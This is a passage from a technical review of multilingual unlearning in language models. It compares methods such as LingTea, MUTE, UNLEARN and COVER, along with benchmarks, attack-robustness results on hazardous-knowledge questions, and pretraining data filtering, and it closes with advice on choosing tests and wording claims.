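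Lu and Koehn's 20 languages included neither English nor the language of the false articles, whereas Lizzo and Heck's sets left out only the test language. The safest reading is that a forget set should include English and every language in which the model learned the fact, and that unrelated languages can't replace them.

### LingTea: a retain loss that adapts to each language

A larger forget set does more damage, so the retain loss has to hold the model together in every language. This is difficult because the usual approach copies the original model's predictions, and those may be poor in a language it barely knows. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed LingTea to deal with this. It works as follows:

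1. For each training passage, pick one of the available languages at random. This avoids a separate training run for every language.
2. On a forget passage, use ordinary gradient ascent.
3. On a retain passage, calculate κ, the average probability that the original model gives to the correct tokens.
4. Use κ to mix two retain losses. One keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, and the other is ordinary training on the text.
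5. Alternate between forget and retain updates.

The retain loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\big) + (1-\kappa)\big(-\log p_\theta(x)\big)$$

averaged over the tokens, where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. If the original gives the tokens of an English passage an average probability of 0.7, copying it makes up 70% of the loss. If it manages only 0.2 on an Urdu passage, 80% of the loss comes from learning the text directly.

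Only the retain part of the method adapts to the language, so any extra forgetting must come from being able to train the model harder to forget before it breaks. The results for BLOOM-3B fit this. Choi and colleagues made it unlearn 32 real facts in nine languages, then had it complete sentences about those facts and about 1,024 other facts. These are the percentages it completed correctly.

| Method | Forgotten, English | Forgotten, high-resource | Forgotten, mid-resource | Other facts, English | Other facts, high-resource | Other facts, mid-resource |
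|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 | 46.6 | 26.8 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 16.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 40.8 | 23.6 | 14.9 |
| LingTea | 19.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 47.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 |

The two methods were about equally effective at making the model forget, but only LingTea did so without lowering scores on the other facts. It raised those scores, probably because the retain examples gave the model practice with this kind of sentence.

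A second experiment, on whole passages, is harder to interpret. LingTea reduced the share of English tokens that BLOOM-3B predicted correctly on the forget passages from 35.8% to 17.8%. But the original model had scored 36.6% on test passages, so it showed no sign of having memorised the forget passages specifically. A model that had never seen them would probably score about 36% too, so 17.8% is over-suppression.

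The paper has other limits. All the test languages were also in the forget set, no model had more than 3 billion parameters, and unlearning was harder when up to four times as many passages had to be forgotten at once.

### LingTea on μ²-Bench

Hwang and colleagues tested LingTea on larger models and in held-out languages. They taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented people in four languages, then used the same languages to make the models unlearn 2, 6 or 10 of those people. They tested the models in these four languages and in four others that they hadn't used for teaching or unlearning. One version of the experiment used only Latin-script languages for training, and another used only non-Latin ones.

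LingTea was compared with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO on seven scores for each of the 12 combinations, which makes 84 comparisons. It came first in 58 of the 84 (69%) in the training languages and 72 (86%) in the held-out languages. The 84 comparisons are not independent, because four of the seven scores are versions of the Knowledge Separability Score.

Coming first didn't mean the facts were gone. The next table shows the share of replies a judge accepted as correct when the models had to forget 6 or 10 people. Each range covers four runs.

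| Model | Training languages, before | Training languages, after LingTea | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 100% | 92–98% | 79–80% | 71–76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 5–56% | 24–41% | 5–27% |

Gemma still answered almost every question correctly in the languages used for unlearning. In one of these runs, the average probability of the right answer fell from 1.00 to 0.50, but 92% of the replies were still correct, because a right answer can lose a lot of probability and remain the most likely one.

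Gemma forgot little because unlearning had to keep 90% of the probability of retained answers. A developer who needs the facts removed would have to accept more damage to those answers. With Qwen, unlearning sometimes went too far. One score measures how easily an outsider could tell the forgotten people from people the model had never seen, and a score of 0 matches the reference model. In one run, LingTea moved this score from −109 to +59, well past the target.

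Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it. LingTea does better than the other methods here, but its loss has no term for held-out languages. It combines random language choice, copying of the original model and the adaptive weight κ, and this comparison doesn't show which of them helps forgetting spread to those languages. Choi and colleagues compared κ with fixed weights, and the adaptive version forgot most, but only in languages that the forget set covered.

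### MUTE: changing one layer where languages meet

If a model's middle layers represent different languages in a shared concept space, a change there should affect all of them at once. Li and colleagues based MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) on this idea. The method uses two measures to choose a single layer, then trains only that layer.

The first measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two languages arrange the same set of questions. At each layer, the researchers record the hidden state at the end of every question. They calculate how similar each question is to every other question within English, which gives a table K, and do the same within Hindi to get a table L. CKA measures how well the tables agree:

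$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The statistic HSIC grows when the two tables have large and small entries in the same places. CKA is 1 when English and Hindi arrange the questions in the same pattern. But CKA ignores rotation and scale, so the two patterns could lie in quite different parts of the space.

The second measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), covers this gap. It takes pairs of sentences with different meanings and asks whether sharing a language makes them more similar:

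$$\text{LRDS} = \text{similarity}_{\text{same language}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{different languages}}$$

If pairs of unrelated sentences have an average similarity of 0.60 when both are in English and 0.45 when one is in English and the other in Hindi, the score is 0.15, so the layer still groups sentences by language. The lowest score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.004.

MUTE accepts layers with above-average CKA and an LRDS below a multiple of the minimum. The researchers set this multiple separately for each model, between 1.5 and 4.4, after looking at the model's curves. The accepted layers were 8 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 to 22 in BLOOM-7B and 19 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. For RMU and SimNPO, the researchers chose the earliest accepted layer where CKA was near its peak, which was layer 9 in Llama.

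### What happens at other layers

The Llama model had learned chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. Li and colleagues made it unlearn the chemistry questions using English, Spanish and Portuguese. This table gives its average accuracy in the four held-out languages: German, French, Italian and Hindi.

| Layer changed | RMU: chemistry | RMU: history and law | SimNPO: chemistry | SimNPO: history and law |
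|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 51.5 | 72.5 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 46.5 |
| 9 (MUTE's choice) | 1.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 66.8 | 50.3 |

At layer 9, both methods removed the chemistry knowledge in languages not used for unlearning, while scores in history and law fell by about 5 points. The result also held when the researchers used German, French and Italian for unlearning and tested the remaining languages. This transfer is impressive because the model had learned the material separately in all seven languages.

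Layer 30 was too late for either method. The researchers explain that the model has retrieved the answer by then and is only preparing to write it. Changing the learning rate and other settings didn't help.

The evidence against changing early layers is weaker, because the harm seems to depend on the method. Changing layer 2 with RMU severely damaged performance in the held-out languages, but with SimNPO it did no more harm than changing layer 9. SimNPO at layer 3, also outside the accepted range, removed nearly all the chemistry knowledge and kept 50.0% on history and law, slightly better than at the layer MUTE chose.

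In Qwen2.5-7B, the rule selected layer 19, which was a poor layer for forgetting. Applying RMU there lowered average chemistry accuracy across 12 languages from 43% to 16%. Applying it at layer 12, which the rule excludes, lowered chemistry accuracy to below 2%, while history and law averaged 11.7% instead of 13.3%. That difference is small, but both scores are too low to test retained knowledge well. A developer can use the two measures to find a starting point but should also try a few layers outside the accepted range.

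A third method, SLUG, makes one large change instead of many small ones. At layer 9, it reduced all of the Llama model's scores to zero. At layer 20, it left chemistry accuracy at 35% and cut accuracy on history and law from 59% to 31%.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training a single layer. The researchers compared RMU at layer 9 with gradient ascent on all layers. When gradient ascent was strong enough to remove the chemistry knowledge, scores on history and law fell to 20%, compared with 55% for RMU. But the two runs differed in method as well as in the layers trained. Running RMU or SimNPO on all layers would isolate the effect of training a single layer.

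Li and colleagues interpret the result as genuine removal, based on a logit-lens test. For English chemistry questions, the lens gave the right answer a probability of 29.4% before unlearning and 1.5% after RMU at layer 9. But the probability was already 23.0% in the base model, before any fine-tuning on these questions. A model that had lost only the fine-tuning should return to about 23%, so 1.5% looks more like scrambled hidden states than missing knowledge. Light retraining would be a better test, since it has brought knowledge back after RMU in other experiments.

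### UNLEARN: removing directions from the weights

UNLEARN doesn't keep training the model until it stops giving the answers. It looks for the directions in the weights that the facts depend on and removes them:

1. Train on the forget facts and record how the weights change. A few directions usually account for most of the change.
2. Do the same for unrelated control facts.
3. Separate the directions particular to the forget facts from those the two sets share.
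4. Remove the remaining directions from the original weights.

A two-dimensional example shows how the third step works. Training on the forget facts moves the weights by (3, 4), and the control facts use the direction (1, 0). The shared part is (3, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 4). Without this step, unlearning would also remove the shared part and harm the control facts.

The last step is a projection. If the columns of U are the directions to remove, each at right angles to the others and with length 1, a projection changes a weight matrix W to

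$$W' = W - UU^{\top}W$$

Afterwards W′ has no component along those directions.

Lizzo and Heck, who developed UNLEARN, used it to remove 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. These are some of their results for Llama 3.

| Unlearned in | Asked in | Forget quality | Utility before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| English | Italian | 0.249 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
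| Spanish | English | 0.182 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| Spanish | Hindi | 0.0001 | 0.41 → 0.19 |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| Hindi | Italian | 0.000001 | 0.61 → 0.40 |

UNLEARN passed the 0.1 threshold between English, Spanish and Italian in all directions, but it failed between Hindi in its native script and the other three. The model also lost the most utility in the cases that failed. After unlearning in Spanish, it lost more than half its utility in Hindi but did not forget the authors in that language. Chinese was similarly difficult in other models.

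The paper describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model. By that description, a high score would mean that nothing had changed. This is probably a mistake, because the original models score close to zero. The scores make sense only if the comparison is with the reference model, as in TOFU.

No other method in the study passed in a language that wasn't used for unlearning. After gradient difference in English, for example, utility was 0.59 in English but only 0.05 in Spanish. The Spanish score is surprisingly low, because when Lu and Koehn used the same kind of objective in English on a Llama 3 model, its accuracy in German and French didn't fall. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between UNLEARN and the other methods.

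### Forgetting too much, or in too many languages

These remedies all try to make unlearning spread, so a developer also needs to check that it doesn't spread to the wrong facts. Shao and colleagues designed their benchmark, CLLPU, to test this by pairing each fact to be forgotten with a similar fact to be kept. For example, a question about the damage from Hurricane Helene is paired with one about Hurricane Milton, another major storm of the same season. If the model can't answer either question after unlearning, the process has damaged its knowledge of recent hurricanes in general.

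The benchmark has 800 such pairs. Starting from a model that had learned all the facts in ten languages, the researchers applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time.

Shao and colleagues set two goals. For some facts, unlearning in one language should make the model forget them in all ten languages. For others, such as details of the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony, the model should forget only in the language used for unlearning and still answer in the other nine. They present the second goal as a stress test of control and don't claim that meeting it removes the knowledge. The second goal also has no natural reference model, since a model trained on the facts in nine languages could carry them over into the tenth.

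Methods left some knowledge behind when they were meant to remove it from every language, and they caused forgetting in other languages when they were meant to target only one. Partial transfer between languages can cause both failures. For example, if unlearning in French halves access to the knowledge in the other nine languages, that is too little forgetting for the first goal and too much for the second.

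Some of the spread was probably just damage to the model, because unlearning could also substantially harm its knowledge of the paired facts, even when its score on a general language benchmark hardly changed.

The best evidence that forgetting can stay within one language is still Lizzo and Heck's experiment with UNLEARN, in which they removed only the language-specific part of the weights.

Someone making a privacy request may want their phone number deleted but not their career history. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors with 20 facts each, and one version splits each actor's facts between the forget and retain sets. It covers five European languages, but each actor appears in only one, so a tester would have to translate the questions to check for leaks across languages.

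### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Forget data needed | Forgetting in unused languages | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated forget set | English and the language in which the model learned the fact | Nearly all false replies gone | None visible on maths and science questions |
| LingTea | All training languages, with retain examples in each | From 79–80% correct to 71–76% (Gemma), from 24–41% to 5–27% (Qwen) | Held to 10% of the probability of retained answers in the training languages |
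| MUTE with SimNPO | Three languages, with retain examples in each | From 72.5% correct to 0% | Retained accuracy in unused languages down from 51.5% to 46.5% |
| UNLEARN | One language, plus control facts | Passes between English, Spanish and Italian, fails for native-script Hindi | Utility down 3% in English and about 15% in Spanish and Italian |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different facts, models and scores, and the amount of forgetting wasn't matched. MUTE has the most striking figures, but its target was a whole school subject. A model can learn to fail on anything that looks like chemistry, and that probably carries across languages more easily than forgetting where two particular people were born while remembering 198 others, which is the kind of task LingTea was tested on.

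The remedies can also be combined. A sensible first attempt would use forget and retain examples in English and in every language in which the fact appears in the training data, as far as the translation budget allows. The developer could run SimNPO on all layers, then in separate runs on a few single layers from the first half of the network, stopping every run at the same amount of forgetting. The best version is the one that leaks least in held-out languages, including one with a different script, while still answering closely related questions correctly. UNLEARN is worth trying when forget examples exist in only one language and the other languages share its script.

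## Deciding which languages and formats to cover, and at what cost

Skow and colleagues' benchmark has 174 combinations of language and script. Any of them can be used for the question and any for the answer, which gives 174 × 174 = 30,276 routes. Asking the original, reference and unlearned models 40 questions on every route would produce about 3.6 million replies. Using 25 wordings of each question would raise that to about 91 million, before adding any encodings or images. Skow and colleagues scored at most 869 routes for each model, about 3% of the total.

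### Testing, translation and damage

Testing takes computing time but leaves the model unchanged. Translating the forget set takes more work because someone has to check the result, and each deletion request needs a new translation. Translating 40 question-answer pairs into 173 other languages produces 6,920 pairs. In 19 of the benchmark's languages, translation or back-translation failed for more than half of the pairs. A developer who uses a language for unlearning can no longer use it to test whether unlearning spreads.

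The third drawback is damage to the model's other abilities, which affects users. Skow and colleagues measured it on nine models, each taught the facts in six languages. They applied SimNPO in English alone, in the best set of three languages, and in all six. These are the averages.

| Unlearned in | Replies that fully reveal a forgotten fact | Gibberish replies about forgotten facts | Probability lost on retained answers |
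|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 12.9 points |
| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 10.5 points |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 13.0 points |

The researchers conclude that unlearning in every language increases the damage to retained facts and to the model's writing. The table only partly supports this. Answers about retained facts worsened by almost exactly the same amount after unlearning in six languages as after unlearning in English. The best set of three did less harm, but the researchers had chosen it partly for that reason. Gibberish increased more than fivefold, though most of the increase appeared with three languages. It occurred in replies about the forgotten facts, so it doesn't show that the model writes worse about anything else. "Every language" here means six, so the harm from unlearning in 174 is unknown.

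### How COVER chooses a few languages

COVER, which Skow and colleagues developed, picks a small set of languages from which unlearning should reach the others. It needs the model before unlearning and some harmless examples in every candidate language, but no translated forget examples. A developer can reuse the harmless examples for later deletion requests and translate each request only into the chosen languages. The basic version works like this:

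1. Take two groups of 100 examples from the retain set, translated into all the candidate languages.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
3. For each example in a source language s, measure its similarity to its own translation in a target language t. Subtract its similarity to the closest wrong example in t.
4. Average these differences to get the margin from s to t.
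5. For every possible set of source languages, give each remaining language the margin of its best source, and average the results.
6. Choose the set with the highest average.

In symbols, with x for an example and T for the languages outside the set S,

$$M_{s\to t} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\Big[\text{sim}(x_i^s, x_i^t) - \max_{j\neq i}\,\text{sim}(x_i^s, x_j^t)\Big], \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\,\max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

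The subtraction in step 3 matters because even unrelated sentences have similar hidden states. If an English sentence has a similarity of 0.80 to its Spanish translation and 0.30 to the nearest wrong Spanish sentence, its margin is 0.50.

Suppose the candidates are English, Spanish and Hindi, and the budget allows two. These are made-up margins:

| Source | To English | To Spanish | To Hindi | Average as the only source |
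|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 0.45 | – | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Hindi | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.15 |

The method picks English and Hindi because that pair leaves the remaining language, Spanish, with the largest margin, 0.50. Spanish and Hindi leave English with 0.45, and English and Spanish leave Hindi with 0.20. It picks Hindi even though Hindi is the weakest source by itself and English and Spanish are the strongest. Covering either English or Spanish mostly reaches the other, so choosing both wastes part of the budget. Hindi is hard to reach from the other languages, so it is worth covering directly.

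The full version of COVER replaces the simple average in step 5 with a weighted score that also accounts for the worst-covered language, how uneven the coverage is, and whether a language has a good second source. The researchers fitted the weights to results from 180 earlier sets of three languages.

### The strongest languages make a poor team

The toy case resembles what happened in practice. One group of three models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. English was their best single language for unlearning and Japanese their worst, but with three languages, the best set included Japanese in all three models, and the worst set included English. These rankings come from one training run per set, and the winning sets stayed first only 24% to 50% of the time when the researchers resampled the test authors, so the exact winners are uncertain.

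They also compared COVER's choice of languages with the three strongest single languages, over three orderings of the training data. With COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese, 25.7% of Llama's replies fully revealed a forgotten fact, compared with 32.4% with the three strongest single languages. For Aya the rates were 25.6% and 29.8%, and for Qwen both were 25.2%. In Llama, the strongest single languages also did worse than three randomly chosen sets, which averaged 28.5%. Finding the strongest single languages had taken 18 trial runs per model and forget examples in all six languages.

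### What COVER gains, and what it leaves

The main test used English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, and two new forget sets, A and B. The table shows residual access, as a percentage, in the three languages not used for unlearning. The "average choice" is the mean over all 20 possible sets of three languages.

| Model and forget set | Average choice | COVER | Best set from an earlier request |
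|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, A | 39.2 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Aya, B | 36.6 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama, A | 48.7 | 44.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama, B | 49.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

COVER reduced residual access by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average choice, but 27% to 45% of the original access remained. Its smallest gain, for Llama on set A, was 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.9 across training orders, so it may be due to chance. Reusing the best set from an earlier request worked at least as well for Llama. For Aya and Qwen, the full version picked the same languages as the simple average, so a developer could skip the fitted weights for those two models.

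Part of the gain comes from adding hard languages to the forget set, which means they no longer count as held out. This still helps a developer, because the model forgets the fact in those languages too. In a test on documents from LUME, another benchmark, COVER lowered residual access in Qwen by 8.7 points across the held-out languages and by 4.8 points across all six languages.

Real news was much harder to unlearn. Skow and colleagues tested COVER on 100 news documents with human translations from LORELEI, a collection built for low-resource languages. COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% in Aya and 2.6% in Qwen when the prompt came from the start of a document, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it came from the middle. For document openings, the published gains imply that roughly 70% of the access remained in Aya and 86% in Qwen. On retained documents, the similarity between Aya's text and the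 correct text also fell by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale.

COVER is an easy way to avoid a bad choice of languages, but three languages chosen with it are still not as effective as all six. Its main tests also involved only six candidate languages. With 174 candidates, there would be 862,924 possible sets of three. Scoring them is easy once the margins are known, but nobody has checked whether the scores still predict forgetting with that many candidates.

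### The price of resisting attacks

Covering more languages and formats can make unlearning more robust. So can using a method that disrupts the whole topic, but this can also damage the model's safe knowledge of neighbouring subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge into WMDP++, adding attacks, including an automated search for adversarial strings, and 100 safe expert questions per field on neighbouring subjects. Some of its biology results are shown below as percentages of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

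| Model | Hazardous questions | Same, under the strongest attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66 | – | 59 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32 | 36 | 58 | 47 |

RMU on Llama-3-8B is the only entry that stays near chance under attack, but it has also lost practically all ability to answer the safe questions. The model may have stopped handling biology questions altogether, in which case it would resist any attack. When Diamant and colleagues put worked examples before the safe questions, it got exactly 25 out of 100 right, as did three models unlearned with other methods. A model that gave the same letter every time would get the same score if the right answers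 were evenly spread over the four letters.

However, losing accuracy on safe questions doesn't guarantee robustness. SimNPO lowered that accuracy almost as much, yet an attack brought accuracy on the hazardous questions back to 60%. Some of that recovery may come from answers contained in the attack string.

The Zephyr results show why a general test is not enough. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the neighbouring questions. The exact size of the losses on neighbouring questions is uncertain because the question set is small, GPT-5.2 wrote it, and only language models checked the biology questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, on which RMU reduced Llama's score from 97% to 25%. All of these tests were in English, so a developer who applies such a method to cover other languages should test neighbouring questions in those languages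 too.

### Filtering the data before training

Developers who know in advance what a model shouldn't learn can remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, about 8% of the web documents. On WMDP questions that are hard to guess from the options alone, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the model scored each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%. General knowledge barely changed, and even the most computationally demanding filter added less than 1% to the computation required.

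The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas training on a few examples can undo some unlearning. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous facts included in a prompt.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

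Neither result shows that filtering works across languages. O'Brien and colleagues used an English web corpus and English test questions, and their list of terms would probably miss the same knowledge written in Hindi or Russian script. Rathi and Radford also trained on English web text. They point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, so a model could also learn from fragments that a filter misses.

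Two experiments with ordinary and invented facts suggest what filtering only one language would miss. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a small English model on Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts. They then asked it to choose among five answers in Persian.

| Removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
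|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences mentioning the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences without the subjects or answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% before seeing any Persian. Deleting only the sentences that seem to state a fact left about two thirds of the advantage over that score, and deleting every mention of the subject still left about 30%. Oji and colleagues attribute this remainder to limited transfer from English. Filtering the Persian text therefore wouldn't fully protect against Persian questions unless the English text was filtered too.

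In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in two languages and controlled how often invented facts appeared in each. When a small English-Arabic model was questioned in one language, training on the fact in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as training on it in the same language. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. An English-only filter could therefore look successful in English tests while the model still learned the same facts from Arabic documents and could give them to anyone asking in Arabic.

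Automatic filters may be biased towards removing text in one language. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a filter for conversations that weaken a model's safety removed English ones 1.46 times as often as others in one dataset, and 1.73 times as often in another where 6.7% of the data was English. The English conversations may have been more harmful, and both datasets contained chat data, not pretraining text. Still, anyone relying on a filter should check its removal rate in each language against documents that people have labelled.

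When a subject is known to be hazardous before training, filtering it out of the training data is the stronger choice, provided the filter covers every language in the data. Filtering can't fulfill a deletion request made after training unless the developer retrains the model.

### Choosing the tests

A tester can get from 30,276 routes to a workable number as follows:

1. Ask the original and reference models about the forget set in each language, script and format that users can reach. Set aside the surfaces where the original barely beats the reference, and record them as uninformative, not as passed.
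2. Rank the rest by the gap between the two models multiplied by likely use. A gap of 0.30 in a language that 20% of users write in (0.06) comes before a gap of 0.60 in one that 5% use (0.03). If the concern is a determined attacker, rank by the gap alone, since an attacker can choose any language.
3. Test the top of the list, then the likely worst cases. These include every language in which the model learned the fact, a well-known language in a different script from the forget set, and foreign-language questions with answers in the language of teaching. Include reworded and adversarial English prompts as well, because these succeeded far more often than plain translations for Gupta and colleagues.
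4. Add a random sample of the remaining languages. If 30 of them show no leak, it is unlikely (at the usual 95% level) that more than about 10% of the rest would fail the same test. Hand-picked languages can't support an estimate like this.
5. Ask about retained facts and safe neighbouring subjects on the same surfaces.

Thirty routes with 40 questions and three models come to 3,600 replies, about a thousandth of the full grid.

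### Wording the claim

No such test can establish that "the model has forgotten Mira Toland." Evaluators should report the languages used for unlearning, the languages and formats tested, the number of questions in each, and the worst result alongside the reference model's score. The number of questions matters because a model that answers none of 40 correctly could still have a true accuracy as high as 7%.

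The claim should also state the intended scope. Shao and colleagues distinguish forgetting in every language from forgetting in English alone, and a model that still answers in French has failed only at the first. The claim should also say how much material was to be forgotten. *Knowledge Beyond Language* reports a persistence rate for NPO of 15% when the forget set was 1% of the invented people, 37% when it was 3%, and 31% when it was 5%, so a good result for one deleted person can't be assumed to hold for a hundred.

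For the invented novelist, an adequate claim might read:

> After unlearning in English, Arabic and Japanese, the model correctly answered at most 3 of 40 questions about Mira Toland and one other author in any of the 12 languages tested. The reference model correctly answered at most 2. The tests used typed questions, with answers in English and in the question's language. Hindi was tested in both scripts. The tests did not include ciphers, code, images, other languages or further training of the model.
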